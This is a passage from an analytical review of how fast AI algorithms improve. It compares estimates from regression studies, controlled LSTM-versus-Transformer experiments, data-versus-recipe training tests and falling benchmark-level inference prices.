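Ho and colleagues also divided the improvement in the models' predictions between compute and methods, which is harder because the two effects don't simply add. Suppose more compute alone would cut a model's errors by 10 points, better methods alone would also cut them by 10, and both together would cut them by 16. Whichever comes first seems to contribute 10 points and the other only 6. Shapley values, a technique from game theory, average each one's contribution over every possible order, which gives 8 points to each.

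By this measure, larger models and datasets account for 60% to 95% of the improvement and algorithms for 5% to 40%. The split depends on which two models one compares:

| Comparison | More parameters and data | Better algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 recurrent network to 2016 LSTM | 59% | 41% |
| 2012 recurrent network to GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| 2018 Transformer to GPT-2 | 95% | 5% |

The LSTM, an improved recurrent network, reads text one token at a time. The Transformer, which replaced it, processes the tokens of a training text in parallel. According to the fit, switching to the Transformer improved performance as much as a 7.2-fold increase in compute (95% interval: 3.3 to 45.7), or nearly two years of progress at the average rate. Ho and colleagues found no clear slowdown in algorithmic progress after the Transformer. They think algorithms' share of overall progress more likely fell because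 spending on compute rose so much.

### The earlier estimate for image recognition

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) were the first to apply the method to AI. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, they fitted a similar equation to more than a hundred networks tested on ImageNet. They found that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy halved about every nine months, with a 95% interval of 3.6 to 25 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year, with a range of 1.4 to 10.

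In computer vision, algorithms account for a larger share of progress than they do in language. Better algorithms explain 25% to 70% of the improvement between pairs of well-known networks, and more compute explains 30% to 55%. Larger datasets explain most of the rest in the comparisons where datasets grew. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, which used the same amount of data, 65% of the improvement came from algorithms and 35% from compute. From AlexNet to a very large network of 2022, 42% came from algorithms, 44% from compute and 15% from data. As with language, compute became more important in later years.

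Nine months is much shorter than the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown found for AlexNet's score. That score is an easy target, but this can't explain much of the difference, although Erdil and Besiroglu attribute part of it to this. They estimate a halving time of 7.7 months at 60% accuracy, a little below AlexNet's level on their stricter measure, which counts only the network's first guess. The choice of target matters more near the top of the scale, where their estimate falls to 0.67 months at 88% accuracy. Another possible reason is that Hernandez and Brown retrained old networks with modern software, which may have made the old methods look better than they were.

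### When better methods and more compute go together

Both fits assume that all developers have equally good methods in any given year. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that differences between developers can bias the estimate if they are related to how much compute or data each developer uses. If the developers with the most compute also have the best methods, the estimate would be too low.

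An invented example shows why. Suppose ten times as much compute adds 10 points to a model's score and a year of better methods adds 5. A year of better methods then raises the score as much as 3.2 times the compute would (the square root of ten), so the true rate of algorithmic progress is a factor of 3.2 a year. Everyone's compute grows tenfold each year, so scores rise by 15 points a year. Every year there are two developers, one with ten times the compute of the other, and the fit estimates the effect of compute from the gap between their scores. In the last two rows, better methods give one of them an extra 2.5 points.

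| Who has the better methods? | Score gap within a year | Yearly rise attributed to compute | Yearly rise left for methods | Estimated yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 10 | 5 | 3.2 |
| The developer with more compute | 12.5 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| The developer with less compute | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 10 |

When larger developers also have better methods, the fit overestimates the effect of compute. It then attributes most of the year-to-year improvement to compute and little to algorithms.

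Whitfill thinks better methods could go with either more or less data. Companies with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers, but a company with better methods may lead the market with less data. He simulated both cases using the dates and dataset sizes from the language-model study. True progress of 45% a year appeared as 16.5% when better methods went with more data (a correlation of 0.5), and as 93% when they went with less. The size of the error depends on how much he assumed developers differ, so these figures are illustrations.

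He also gives some evidence that the published estimate of the rate of progress is too high. In experiments that keep the method fixed, the exponent β in the scaling law is about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues get about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is divided by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small would make progress look nine times too fast. Correcting it would lengthen the doubling time from eight months to about six years, and algorithms would then improve by only 12% a year, more slowly than chip performance per dollar.

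Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and the factor of nine is probably too large. Ho and colleagues attribute the low exponent to the scale of the models in their data. Their preferred equation also leaves out E, the loss that scaling cannot remove. Omitting E lowers the fitted exponent, but it should also shrink the yearly term, so the ratio of the two, which gives the rate of progress, may change very little. They report that adding E back hardly affected the doubling time.

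Updated data has also widened the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* now gives the 2024 study's estimate as 3× a year, with a 95% interval of 1.5× to 64×. This interval assumes the equation is right, so it doesn't account for the bias Whitfill describes.

### Measuring the value of compute within a model family

One way to avoid the problem is to compare models of different sizes that a single developer trained in the same way, and estimate from them how much additional compute improves performance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a later study by Ho and others, does this in two steps.

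The first step puts models on a common scale. The researchers used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. This allows comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmark, but it reduces each model's abilities to a single number.

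The second step relates capability C to training compute F:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is the value of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. The researchers estimated k within three families of Meta's Llama models and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

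The estimate depends heavily on which model family is used to set k. It is 5× a year with the first Llama models, 4× with Llama 2, and 20× with Llama 3.1. The researchers are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it, so their full range is 1× to 50×. Tracking the models with the best methods for their time, instead of the most capable ones, gives 9× a year. Epoch AI lists 20× from an ordinary regression in the same study, and the single-score lines gave about 10×.

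These figures also suggest that better methods and data account for a little over half of the progress in the best models. Capability at the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Better methods and data would have added about 0.3 of that without any extra compute. The remaining 0.25 would require compute to grow by a factor of about 4.5 a year, close to the actual factor of 5. But the contribution of better methods and data could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 units, so this agreement may be partly luck. The calculation also assumes that k stays the same over time and at every scale, which the researchers had too little data to test in detail.

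In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) apply a similar idea to a model's time horizon, a measure used by the research organisation METR. The time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In their framework, its growth equals a constant times the sum of the growth in compute and the growth in algorithmic efficiency. They compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Alibaba Qwen2.5 families, and found that a single constant fitted both families fairly well. From this they estimate algorithmic progress of about 3.5× a year, and Epoch AI gives an interval of 2× to 40×. The time horizons were rough, since most were inferred from other benchmarks.

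### Separating developers from the field as a whole

Another approach is to estimate each developer's advantage directly. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test. They left out reasoning models because they had no data on the compute those models use when answering. Their equation is:

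log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the score to one minus the score. The period term covers progress that all developers share, the developer term covers a company's lasting advantage, and the remainder covers anything specific to one model.

Shared progress between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024, was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute. The midpoints of the two periods are about 20 months apart, so this is roughly 3.5× a year. All of the gain came between the first and middle periods. The estimate also depends on which models are included. For the 122 models from major developers, the estimated gain is only about 2.2-fold, which is statistically indistinguishable from no gain. For the half of those models with the most compute,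 it is about 50-fold.

The differences between developers are larger than the shared gain. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently and Microsoft about 61 times as efficiently. Part of Microsoft's advantage may come from training on synthetic text written by larger models, since the estimate doesn't count the compute those models used. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

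These results don't settle the direction of Whitfill's bias. Major developers have better methods than small ones, which would make a simple fit underestimate progress. But among the developers in the study, those that train larger models seem to use compute somewhat less efficiently, which would make the fit overestimate progress. This second pattern isn't statistically significant.

Mertens and colleagues then break down two changes over the period. One is the rise in the best score, from Meta's Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. The other is the fall in the compute that major developers needed to score about 15%, after correcting for guessing.

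| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Best model | Smallest model scoring about 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Change in compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's advantage | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Peculiar to the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, the extra compute alone would have raised the score by more than it actually rose. Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, which would make access to compute more important than secret methods for any company that wants to lead. At the 15% level, better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of 50, with shared and proprietary advances contributing about equally. Nvidia made the final model in that comparison, Minitron 4B, by cutting down a larger model and distilling it, so some of the 50-fold saving comes from distillation.

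The frontier result probably exaggerates the role of compute. Compute rose about 5,000-fold in the 19 months between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. At the usual rate of fivefold a year, the largest training runs would have grown only about 13-fold in that time. Part of the difference arises because Llama 2 was not at the frontier when it was released, since OpenAI had released the stronger GPT-4 four months earlier. GPT-4.5's compute is also an outside estimate. If that estimate is too high, the model would look unusually inefficient, as it does in the table (−1.3). With 13-fold growth, the same equation would give about 0.9 for compute and 0.7 for shared progress, a much more even split. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the models whose compute came from that outside source, and compute still dominated, but this check doesn't fix the problem of using Llama 2 as the starting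 point.

### The estimates compared

Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude. The table suggests a most likely range of about 3× to 6× a year for language models, since the lower estimates come from several different study designs and the higher ones vary greatly with the choice of models. That range is above the rate of improvement in chips per dollar, though some intervals extend low enough to include the chip rate. It doesn't establish whether efficiency has grown faster than total training compute. The agreement among the lower estimates is also weaker evidence than it looks, because two of the studies rely on Llama 3.1 and none has good data on the compute used in post-training, the later stage that includes reasoning training.

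The factors below show how much the training compute needed for a fixed result falls each year. The ranges for *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* partly reflect the choice of models or score, so they aren't all ordinary confidence intervals.

| Study | Yearly factor | Interval or range | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 2.5 | 1.4–10 | Image recognition since 2012 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models*, as published | 2.8 | 1.8–6.3 | Pre-training, text prediction, 2012–2023 |
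| The same study, updated data | 3 | 1.5–64 | As above |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 | 2–40 | Time horizon on METR's tasks |
| Mertens and colleagues | about 3.5 | Not given | Progress shared by all developers, MMLU-Pro, 2022–2025 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6 | 1–50 | Combined benchmarks, most capable models |
| The same study, best methods for their time | 9 | 3–40 | Combined benchmarks, most efficient models |
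| The same study, single-score lines | 10 | 2–400 | Catching up with an earlier capability |
| The same study, ordinary regression | 20 | 7–40 | Combined benchmarks |

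## Experiments that train old and new methods side by side

The estimates in the last section come from models that developers trained for their own purposes. A newer model usually differs from an older one in its design, data and developer all at once, and statistical methods can only partly separate their effects. An experimenter can change one of these factors and keep the rest fixed. But training a large language model dozens of times would cost far more than a university can spend, so the models in these experiments are tiny by commercial standards.

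### Putting old parts into a new model

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues) compares the LSTM, which led the field until about 2017, with the Transformer. An LSTM carries a fixed-size memory forward as it reads, while a Transformer uses a mechanism called attention to let each token draw directly on the tokens before it.

Gundlach and colleagues began with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, about a fifty-thousandth the size of GPT-3. They swapped in one older component at a time, retuned the learning rate each time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, which every version could reach.

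| Newer component | Gain over the older one |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer's calculation instead of after it | 1.87× |
| Adam, a rule for adjusting the parameters, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary codes for each token's position in the text | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a function applied inside each layer | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm, a simpler form of rescaling | 1.09× |
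| Newer schedules for lowering the learning rate | under 1.05× |

These gains are small, and they overlap. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer with the older rescaling, position codes, layer function and schedule. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. For the whole step from an LSTM to the modern Transformer, multiplying the gains predicts 21.7×, but the experiment gave 7.9×. Their explanation is that old parts work worse in a new design than in an old one, as a Model T engine probably would in a modern car. Swapping parts one by one therefore exaggerates what each contributed.

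The size of the overlap depends partly on how the results are analyzed. The 1.33× figure comes from curves fitted across many model sizes. Comparing individual training runs instead gives 2.7× for the same changes, which is much closer to the predicted 3.55×. The same comparison gives 5.9× for the step from the LSTM.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, found almost no overlap between gains in a similar test. They added components to a small copy of OpenAI's GPT-2 and counted the training steps each version needed to match the plain model's final loss. At about 50 million parameters, the separate gains from layer normalisation, rotary codes and FlashAttention (a faster way of computing attention) multiply to 3.65×, and the three together gave 3.48×. At 110 million parameters, the product was 1.92× and the combined gain 1.80×. The amount of overlap may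 depend on which components are combined.

Sanderson and colleagues wanted to know which methods help at every scale and which need a lot of compute to pay off. They put layer normalisation and rotary codes in the group that helps everywhere. Yet the combined gain fell by almost half when the model doubled in size. Two attention methods that they expected to need scale moved the other way:

| Method | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
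|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position codes | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Multi-query attention, which saves memory | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention, which skips some earlier tokens | 0.52× | 0.96× |

The pattern fits their theory only loosely, and the measurements are rough. Each run lasted 50,000 steps, while a full run takes about 600,000. In the larger model, both attention methods ended with a lower loss than the plain model, so their gains should have been at least 1 by definition. Two model sizes this close together also can't establish a trend. FlashAttention cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320, but counting operations barely captures this speedup because the model does the same arithmetic.

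### Why the Transformer's advantage grows

To measure the effect of scale over a wider range, Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a series of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformer. They took the lowest loss each design reached at each amount of compute C, subtracted 1.9 (their estimate of the loss that no model can remove), and fitted a curve to the remainder:

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

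Modern Transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

With these exponents, halving the removable loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute for a Transformer and about 31,000 times as much for an LSTM. The Transformer's compute advantage therefore grows as the loss falls. At a loss of 5.3 (3.4 after the subtraction), the LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. At a loss of 4.4 (2.5 after the subtraction), it needs 29 times as much. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4.

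This is a scale-dependent improvement. If the exponents were equal, the advantage would be the same at every size. The retro Transformer comes close to that, with an exponent of −0.089 against the modern one's −0.093, and Gundlach and colleagues treat the post-2017 components as independent of scale. That is reasonable within the range of their experiments, but over seven orders of magnitude the small difference in exponents would roughly double the modern version's advantage.

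Gundlach and colleagues identify one other change whose benefit depends on scale, in how developers divide compute between parameters and training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised spending most of any extra compute on a larger model. With ten times the compute, a developer would use about 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as much text. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that the two should grow about equally, or roughly threefold each. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this change by putting both recommendations into DeepMind's scaling law, and didn't train models to measure it. Under that law, the two recommendations are about equally good at 10¹⁹ FLOP, but the older one needs about 3.4 times as much compute as the newer one at 10²² FLOP and about 7 times as much at 10²³.

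Extrapolating everything to the compute of 2023's large training runs, about 10²² FLOP on the trend they use, gives:

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,360

Switching from the LSTM to the Transformer accounts for a factor of 352, switching from Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's for 3.7, and everything else for 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, these are about 72%, 16% and 12% of the gain. The paper's 2025 version gave a much higher total of 6,930, so the total is sensitive to details of the fit.

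A 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 is a factor of about 2.1 a year. That is faster than chip performance per dollar improved, but much slower than the compute used in the largest runs grew. *Algorithmic progress in language models* extrapolated a 22,000-fold gain, which is about 6.5 times larger. Better data and methods that these experiments did not test could explain the difference.

For small models, however, Gundlach and colleagues find a gain of only about 20-fold over a decade when they add estimates from other papers to their own measurements. Moore's law would give 32-fold over the same period. In these experiments, algorithms for small language models therefore improved more slowly than hardware, and the methods that did outpace hardware needed large amounts of it to show their advantage.

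### How far the lines can stretch

Epoch AI objects that the LSTM experiments stop below 10¹⁷ FLOP, five orders of magnitude short of the runs they are supposed to describe. The scaling lines could bend over that range. Even if they stay straight, small errors in their slopes greatly change the estimated total gain. When Gundlach and colleagues held the measured losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed and changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the total in every case, so the paper's account of where the gains came from is more robust than its estimate of their size.

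For a fair comparison, the old method also needs settings that suit it. Gundlach and colleagues took most of the LSTM's settings from a strong 2017 paper. That paper recommends dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training so that it doesn't memorise a small dataset. On a large web dataset, removing dropout lowered the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. By the LSTM's fitted curve, the same improvement would have taken about eight times the compute, which is as much as the Transformer's entire advantage at a loss of 5.3. There may be other unsuitable settings that they didn't find, since researchers spent years working out how to scale Transformers and hardly any time doing the same for LSTMs.

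Better tuning of the LSTMs would probably shrink the Transformer's advantage at any one size, but it would change the slope only if it helped large LSTMs more than small ones. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study of speech models that also found a steeper slope for Transformers, which is some outside support for a real difference. They also cite a study that found little difference between ordinary Transformers and models that mix the two designs.

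Untuned baselines distort comparisons between recent designs too. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that differences between architectures can nearly disappear in 1.3-billion-parameter models when researchers tune every model carefully, not just the new one. Its retuned version of a standard 8-billion-parameter Transformer scored 2.5 points higher than Nvidia's version, with the same data and compute. According to Gundlach and colleagues, papers that introduce a method report larger gains than later papers do, and untuned baselines may help explain why.

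Other choices make their total too low. Instead of training a mixture of experts, a kind of Transformer that uses only some of its parameters on each token, they took a gain of 2× from the literature and applied it at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain is larger and grows with compute. The studies disagree about its size, with one putting it at 7× at 10²² FLOP and the other at 20× at only 10²⁰. Using 7× in place of 2× would raise the total from 3,360 to nearly 12,000. Sanderson and colleagues' estimate of 7× to 11× is weaker evidence because its upper end comes from comparing the chip-hours used for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1, which differ in much more than this one method.

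The length of the training texts also matters. Every model trained on passages of just 128 tokens, perhaps a hundred words. At that length, a Transformer gains little from its ability to look back over a long document, or from the later inventions that made long documents practical to process.

### Progress relative to what?

Scale dependence makes it hard to give a single yearly rate of algorithmic progress. Suppose a developer trains a modern mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, keeping the design the same and increasing only the compute, by 4.2-fold annually. How fast are the developer's algorithms improving?

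Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the efficiency gain relative to an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, because the advantage over an LSTM increases as models get larger. Relative to a dense Transformer, which uses all its parameters on every token, the gain stays at 2× every year, so its growth rate is zero. The two calculations use the same models and differ only in the old method used for comparison.

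The zero depends on their assumption that a mixture of experts gives the same gain at every scale, which conflicts with the studies that Forethought cites. But any improvement whose gain depends on scale creates the same difficulty. If a developer adopted the Transformer in 2018 and invented nothing afterward, it would still appear to make rapid algorithmic progress when compared with an LSTM, as long as budgets grew.

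Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that this explains most of the eight-month halving time in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. That study's equation assumes that a better method helps equally at every scale, so the Transformer's growing advantage appears in the results as a steady stream of new ideas. Byrnes calls the result "mostly a weird artifact" of the method, which goes a little far because the saving from switching to Transformers is real. A company that had kept using LSTMs would have needed hundreds of times as much compute by 2023. But nobody at the frontier still uses LSTMs, and the saving relative to them is weak evidence of how quickly researchers were finding better methods in any particular year.

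This makes the earlier comparison with hardware harder to interpret. A new chip that does twice as many operations per dollar does so for roughly any size of job. But the factor of 2.1 a year applies only to developers whose training runs grew with the frontier, and they got part of it only because they bought more hardware.

### How much of the gain is data

The fast rates in earlier sections have two possible explanations, scale dependence and better training text. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek-V3 came almost six years after GPT-2. At Epoch's best guess of 10× efficiency gains a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, but the two designs don't look different enough to account for that.

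Epoch AI credits Beren Millidge with the best argument that most of the difference comes from data. Developers trained GPT-2's generation of models on largely uncurated web pages. They now filter and rewrite their text heavily, and they generate much of it with other models for the tasks they care about. They also buy human-made training data from companies such as Surge AI, which has annual revenue of over $1 billion. Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better.

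Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed for training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the larger model it learned from and took about 3% as much compute to train, not counting the larger model's own training.

Gundlach and colleagues couldn't test any of this because they measure progress by loss, and a model's loss on one collection of text can't be compared with its loss on another. An experiment from September 2026 avoided the problem by scoring models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers took one public training recipe, beginning with GPT-2's, and one public text collection. They trained models with all 49 combinations at one level of compute, and with a smaller selection at five levels, up to 10¹⁹ FLOP.

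| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Total gain | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| Newer text collection | 12.0× | 1.51 |
| Newer model recipe | 3.7× | 1.24 |
| Both, if the gains multiplied | 44× | 1.87 |
| Both, as measured | about 15× | 1.57 |

Data contributed more than recipes did, as Millidge would predict. The researchers also conclude that the two kinds of gain are mostly independent, which is odd given the joint result. If they were independent, using both should reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 44, but the measured reduction was a factor of about 15.

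The claim of independence rests on a different calculation. Across the 49 combinations, adding a fixed bonus for each recipe to a fixed bonus for each text collection explains 88% of the variation in scores. The newest recipe and newest text together could still show a large shortfall, since they are only one of the 49 combinations. The researchers also trained each of those models only once. In addition, test points don't convert into compute at a constant rate. Scores may respond differently to extra compute when a model needs very little of it to match the 2019 result, so gains that add up in test points can still overlap when measured in compute.

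The figure to use for the combined gain from data and recipes is 15×, but it makes the division of credit less certain. Crediting data with its full 12× leaves only about 1.25× for recipes, while crediting recipes with their full 3.7× leaves about 4× for data, which makes the two nearly equal. Averaging over the two orders of assigning credit, similar to the Shapley values described earlier, gives about 7× for data and 2.1× for recipes.

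The joint factor of 1.57 per year is barely above the yearly improvement in AI chips per dollar, and the factor for the recipes alone is well below it. This is consistent with the slow progress that Gundlach and colleagues found for small models, although the two experiments cover different years and measure different things.

The choice of test especially affects comparisons between datasets. The Pile, which mixes scientific papers, legal opinions, patents and computer code, did worse than the 2019 collection of ordinary web pages. The researchers suspect that patents don't help much with multiple-choice questions in plain English. The ranking might change on a test of programming or law.

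A 12-fold gain from data is also unlikely to hold at the frontier. Careful selection helps a small model a great deal because the model has little capacity to spare for junk. But filtering also discards text, and a large training run needs a lot of text. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) found that a popular filter for pairs of images and captions, which keeps about a tenth of the pool, helps at low compute but hurts at high compute, when the model has seen each remaining example dozens of times. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found something similar for text. Large models trained for long enough on unfiltered data caught up with models trained on filtered data, and even benefited from text that a filter would remove.

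The Transformer's advantage grows with scale, so if the benefit of filtering shrinks in this way, experiments on small models would overstate the importance of data and understate that of architecture. Neither filtering study tests synthetic text or material from paid experts, which add to the supply of data instead of reducing it. One comparison that Gundlach and colleagues cite, at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, reports a 10-fold gain for its own filtered collection but finds most common web collections within a factor of three of one another.

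### An itemised account

Byrnes tries to list everything that people have counted as algorithmic progress in language models. He says he has no experience training them, and most of his figures are guesses based on other people's work, but his categories help explain why estimates differ so much.

He thinks improvements to the core learning method, apart from the Transformer, have cut the compute needed by less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year. He considers the inventions that let models handle long documents very important but gives no figure for them. Better data is another category, as are changes such as training on human feedback and step-by-step reasoning, which gave models new abilities that a saving in compute doesn't describe well.

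The remaining category is engineering that makes a particular program run faster on particular chips. Byrnes thinks this might make a program 20× faster than a hasty first version, but the gains can't keep compounding, because nobody can use more than 100% of a chip. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply to an earlier version of his post, put the gain at about 2×, based on the fairly steady share of chip capacity in use, described earlier. Both can be right, because it takes constant work to keep that share from falling as clusters grow.

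Work that makes better use of chips is easy to count twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, but they are hard to connect, so each runs at 40% of its peak speed instead of 60%. Its engineers then bring the figure back to 60%. They might call that a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but an outsider who multiplies it by the growth in the number of chips would count the same improvement as both software and hardware.

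Byrnes tests his account on nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Karpathy estimates that GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019 and that nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less after seven years. Byrnes suggests this breakdown:

| Source of the saving | Factor | Share (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% |
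| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 25% |
| Engineering for particular chips | 2.5 | 14% |
| Better data | 8 | 33% |

Only the total of 600 and the hardware trend are based on measurements. He chose the other three factors to see whether plausible values could multiply to the total, and other values would work too. The total is still informative because it compares two real training runs. Dividing it by the hardware factor leaves 100× for all software over seven years, or about 1.9× a year, compared with about 1.3× a year for hardware. With cheaper chips alone, training a GPT-2 would still have cost around $7,000.

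None of these experiments covers post-training, the source of many recent gains, including the roughly 10× gain that Ho and Berg estimated for the first reasoning models. Forethought expects much of post-training to depend on scale, because a model that learns by trial and error has to succeed occasionally to learn anything, and small models often don't succeed at all. That seems likely, but nobody has yet trained reasoning models of different sizes with both old and new methods to measure how the gain changes with compute.

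## What the falling price of using AI shows

The evidence on AI in the last three sections is mostly about training, but customers mostly pay for inference. A model trained with less compute isn't necessarily cheaper to use, since reasoning models can take less compute to train but more to run. Developers rarely publish how much compute an answer takes, but they publish their prices, which are the best public evidence on inference.

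Most developers charge by the token, with one rate for text the model reads and a higher one for text it writes. The price of a result is roughly a product of four factors:

price of a result = tokens × operations per token × cost per operation × markup

Markup here means price divided by cost, so it is below 1 when a company sells at a loss. Better algorithms mainly reduce the first two factors, better chips reduce the third, and competition reduces the fourth. If all four halved, the price would fall by a factor of 16, but better algorithms would account for only a factor of 4.

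A price can also fall without a new model. In summer 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model, from $1 to 20 cents per million tokens read, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. OpenAI also cut the price of its mid-tier model by 20% and left its flagship at $5. An outsider can't tell from the price alone whether OpenAI had found a cheaper way to run Luna or had accepted a smaller margin.

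### The cheapest model at each score

In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, Emberson and Roodman (2026) estimate how fast the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen since 2023. They use five benchmarks, which Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* lists as a mock version of the AIME mathematics exam, FrontierMath, the science questions of GPQA Diamond, chess puzzles and Mystery Game Puzzles. For each score and date, they find the cheapest model that reaches the score, counting both the price per token and the number of tokens used. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter. At that rate, 0.53⁴ or about 8% of the original cost remains after a year, a 13-fold fall.

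Roodman and Bye (2026) give an example in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of the report. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, after correcting for guessing (81.25% before the correction), for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall. This is faster than the average rate of 13× a year, which would give a 47-fold fall over 18 months. Luna's price cut may explain part of the difference, if Epoch AI used the reduced price.

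The rate also varies with the task. Costs fell by a factor of 7 to 10 a year on the games and by a factor of 16 to 19 a year on mathematics.

The price of achieving a given benchmark score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by 66% a quarter, or 75× a year. Two years later it falls by 32% a quarter, or 4.7× a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a new level can briefly charge a premium, which competition then removes. They don't test this explanation, and Pplware reports that the slowdown appears in only three of the five benchmarks. If they are right, much of the early fall comes from shrinking markups, and the later rate is a better guide to technical progress. The early fall may also be faster because developers build record-setting models to be capable and only later make economical versions.

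Prices may also have fallen more than costs. Nils Lehr, a reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's summary, pointed out that investors have let AI companies run large losses, so part of the price fall may be a subsidy to users.

Epoch AI compares the 13× annual fall in the price of using AI with the price of computing, which fell by a factor of 1.51 a year between 1940 and 2001. It describes AI as getting cheaper "six times faster", which is the ratio of the logarithms of the two rates and means that computing took a little over six years to fall in price as much as AI does in one. The computing series ends in 2001, but the performance per dollar of AI chips has recently grown at nearly the same rate, 1.49× a year. Cheaper computing is one of the reasons AI is getting cheaper, so dividing 13 by 1.49 leaves about 8.7× a year for algorithms, markup and everything else.

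Emberson and Roodman have reservations about the comparison. According to Pplware, they note that the older series track market prices of fairly uniform products, while the "price of thought" covers a varied and changing set of services. There are only three years of data and several reasonable ways to average them, and Tom's Hardware notes that the figures for AI before 2023 are extrapolated. Customers also don't switch every time a cheaper model appears, so they save less than the estimate implies. Emberson and Roodman still consider it indisputable that the price has fallen very fast.

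### Separating algorithms from chips and margins

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to isolate the contribution of algorithms. To calculate the cost of running a benchmark, they multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price then available, using archived price lists from April 2024 to November 2025. They fitted an equation in which the logarithm of the cost depends on the score and the date. Their main estimates exclude any model that cost more and scored lower than an earlier one.

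The cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7 a year on the mock AIME. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing software bugs, the estimate was a factor of 4.7 a year, but it is based on so few models that the 90% interval includes a price rise.

An earlier Epoch AI study found prices falling much faster, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the score. Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for the difference. The earlier study followed the price per token, so it missed the growing number of tokens that newer models use. It also included the first years of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast, and it had far fewer models for each benchmark.

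To remove the effect of shrinking margins, Gundlach and colleagues repeated the calculation with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Many companies can sell access to the same open model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. They then divided the result by the yearly improvement in hardware price-performance, which they estimated at a factor of 1.43.

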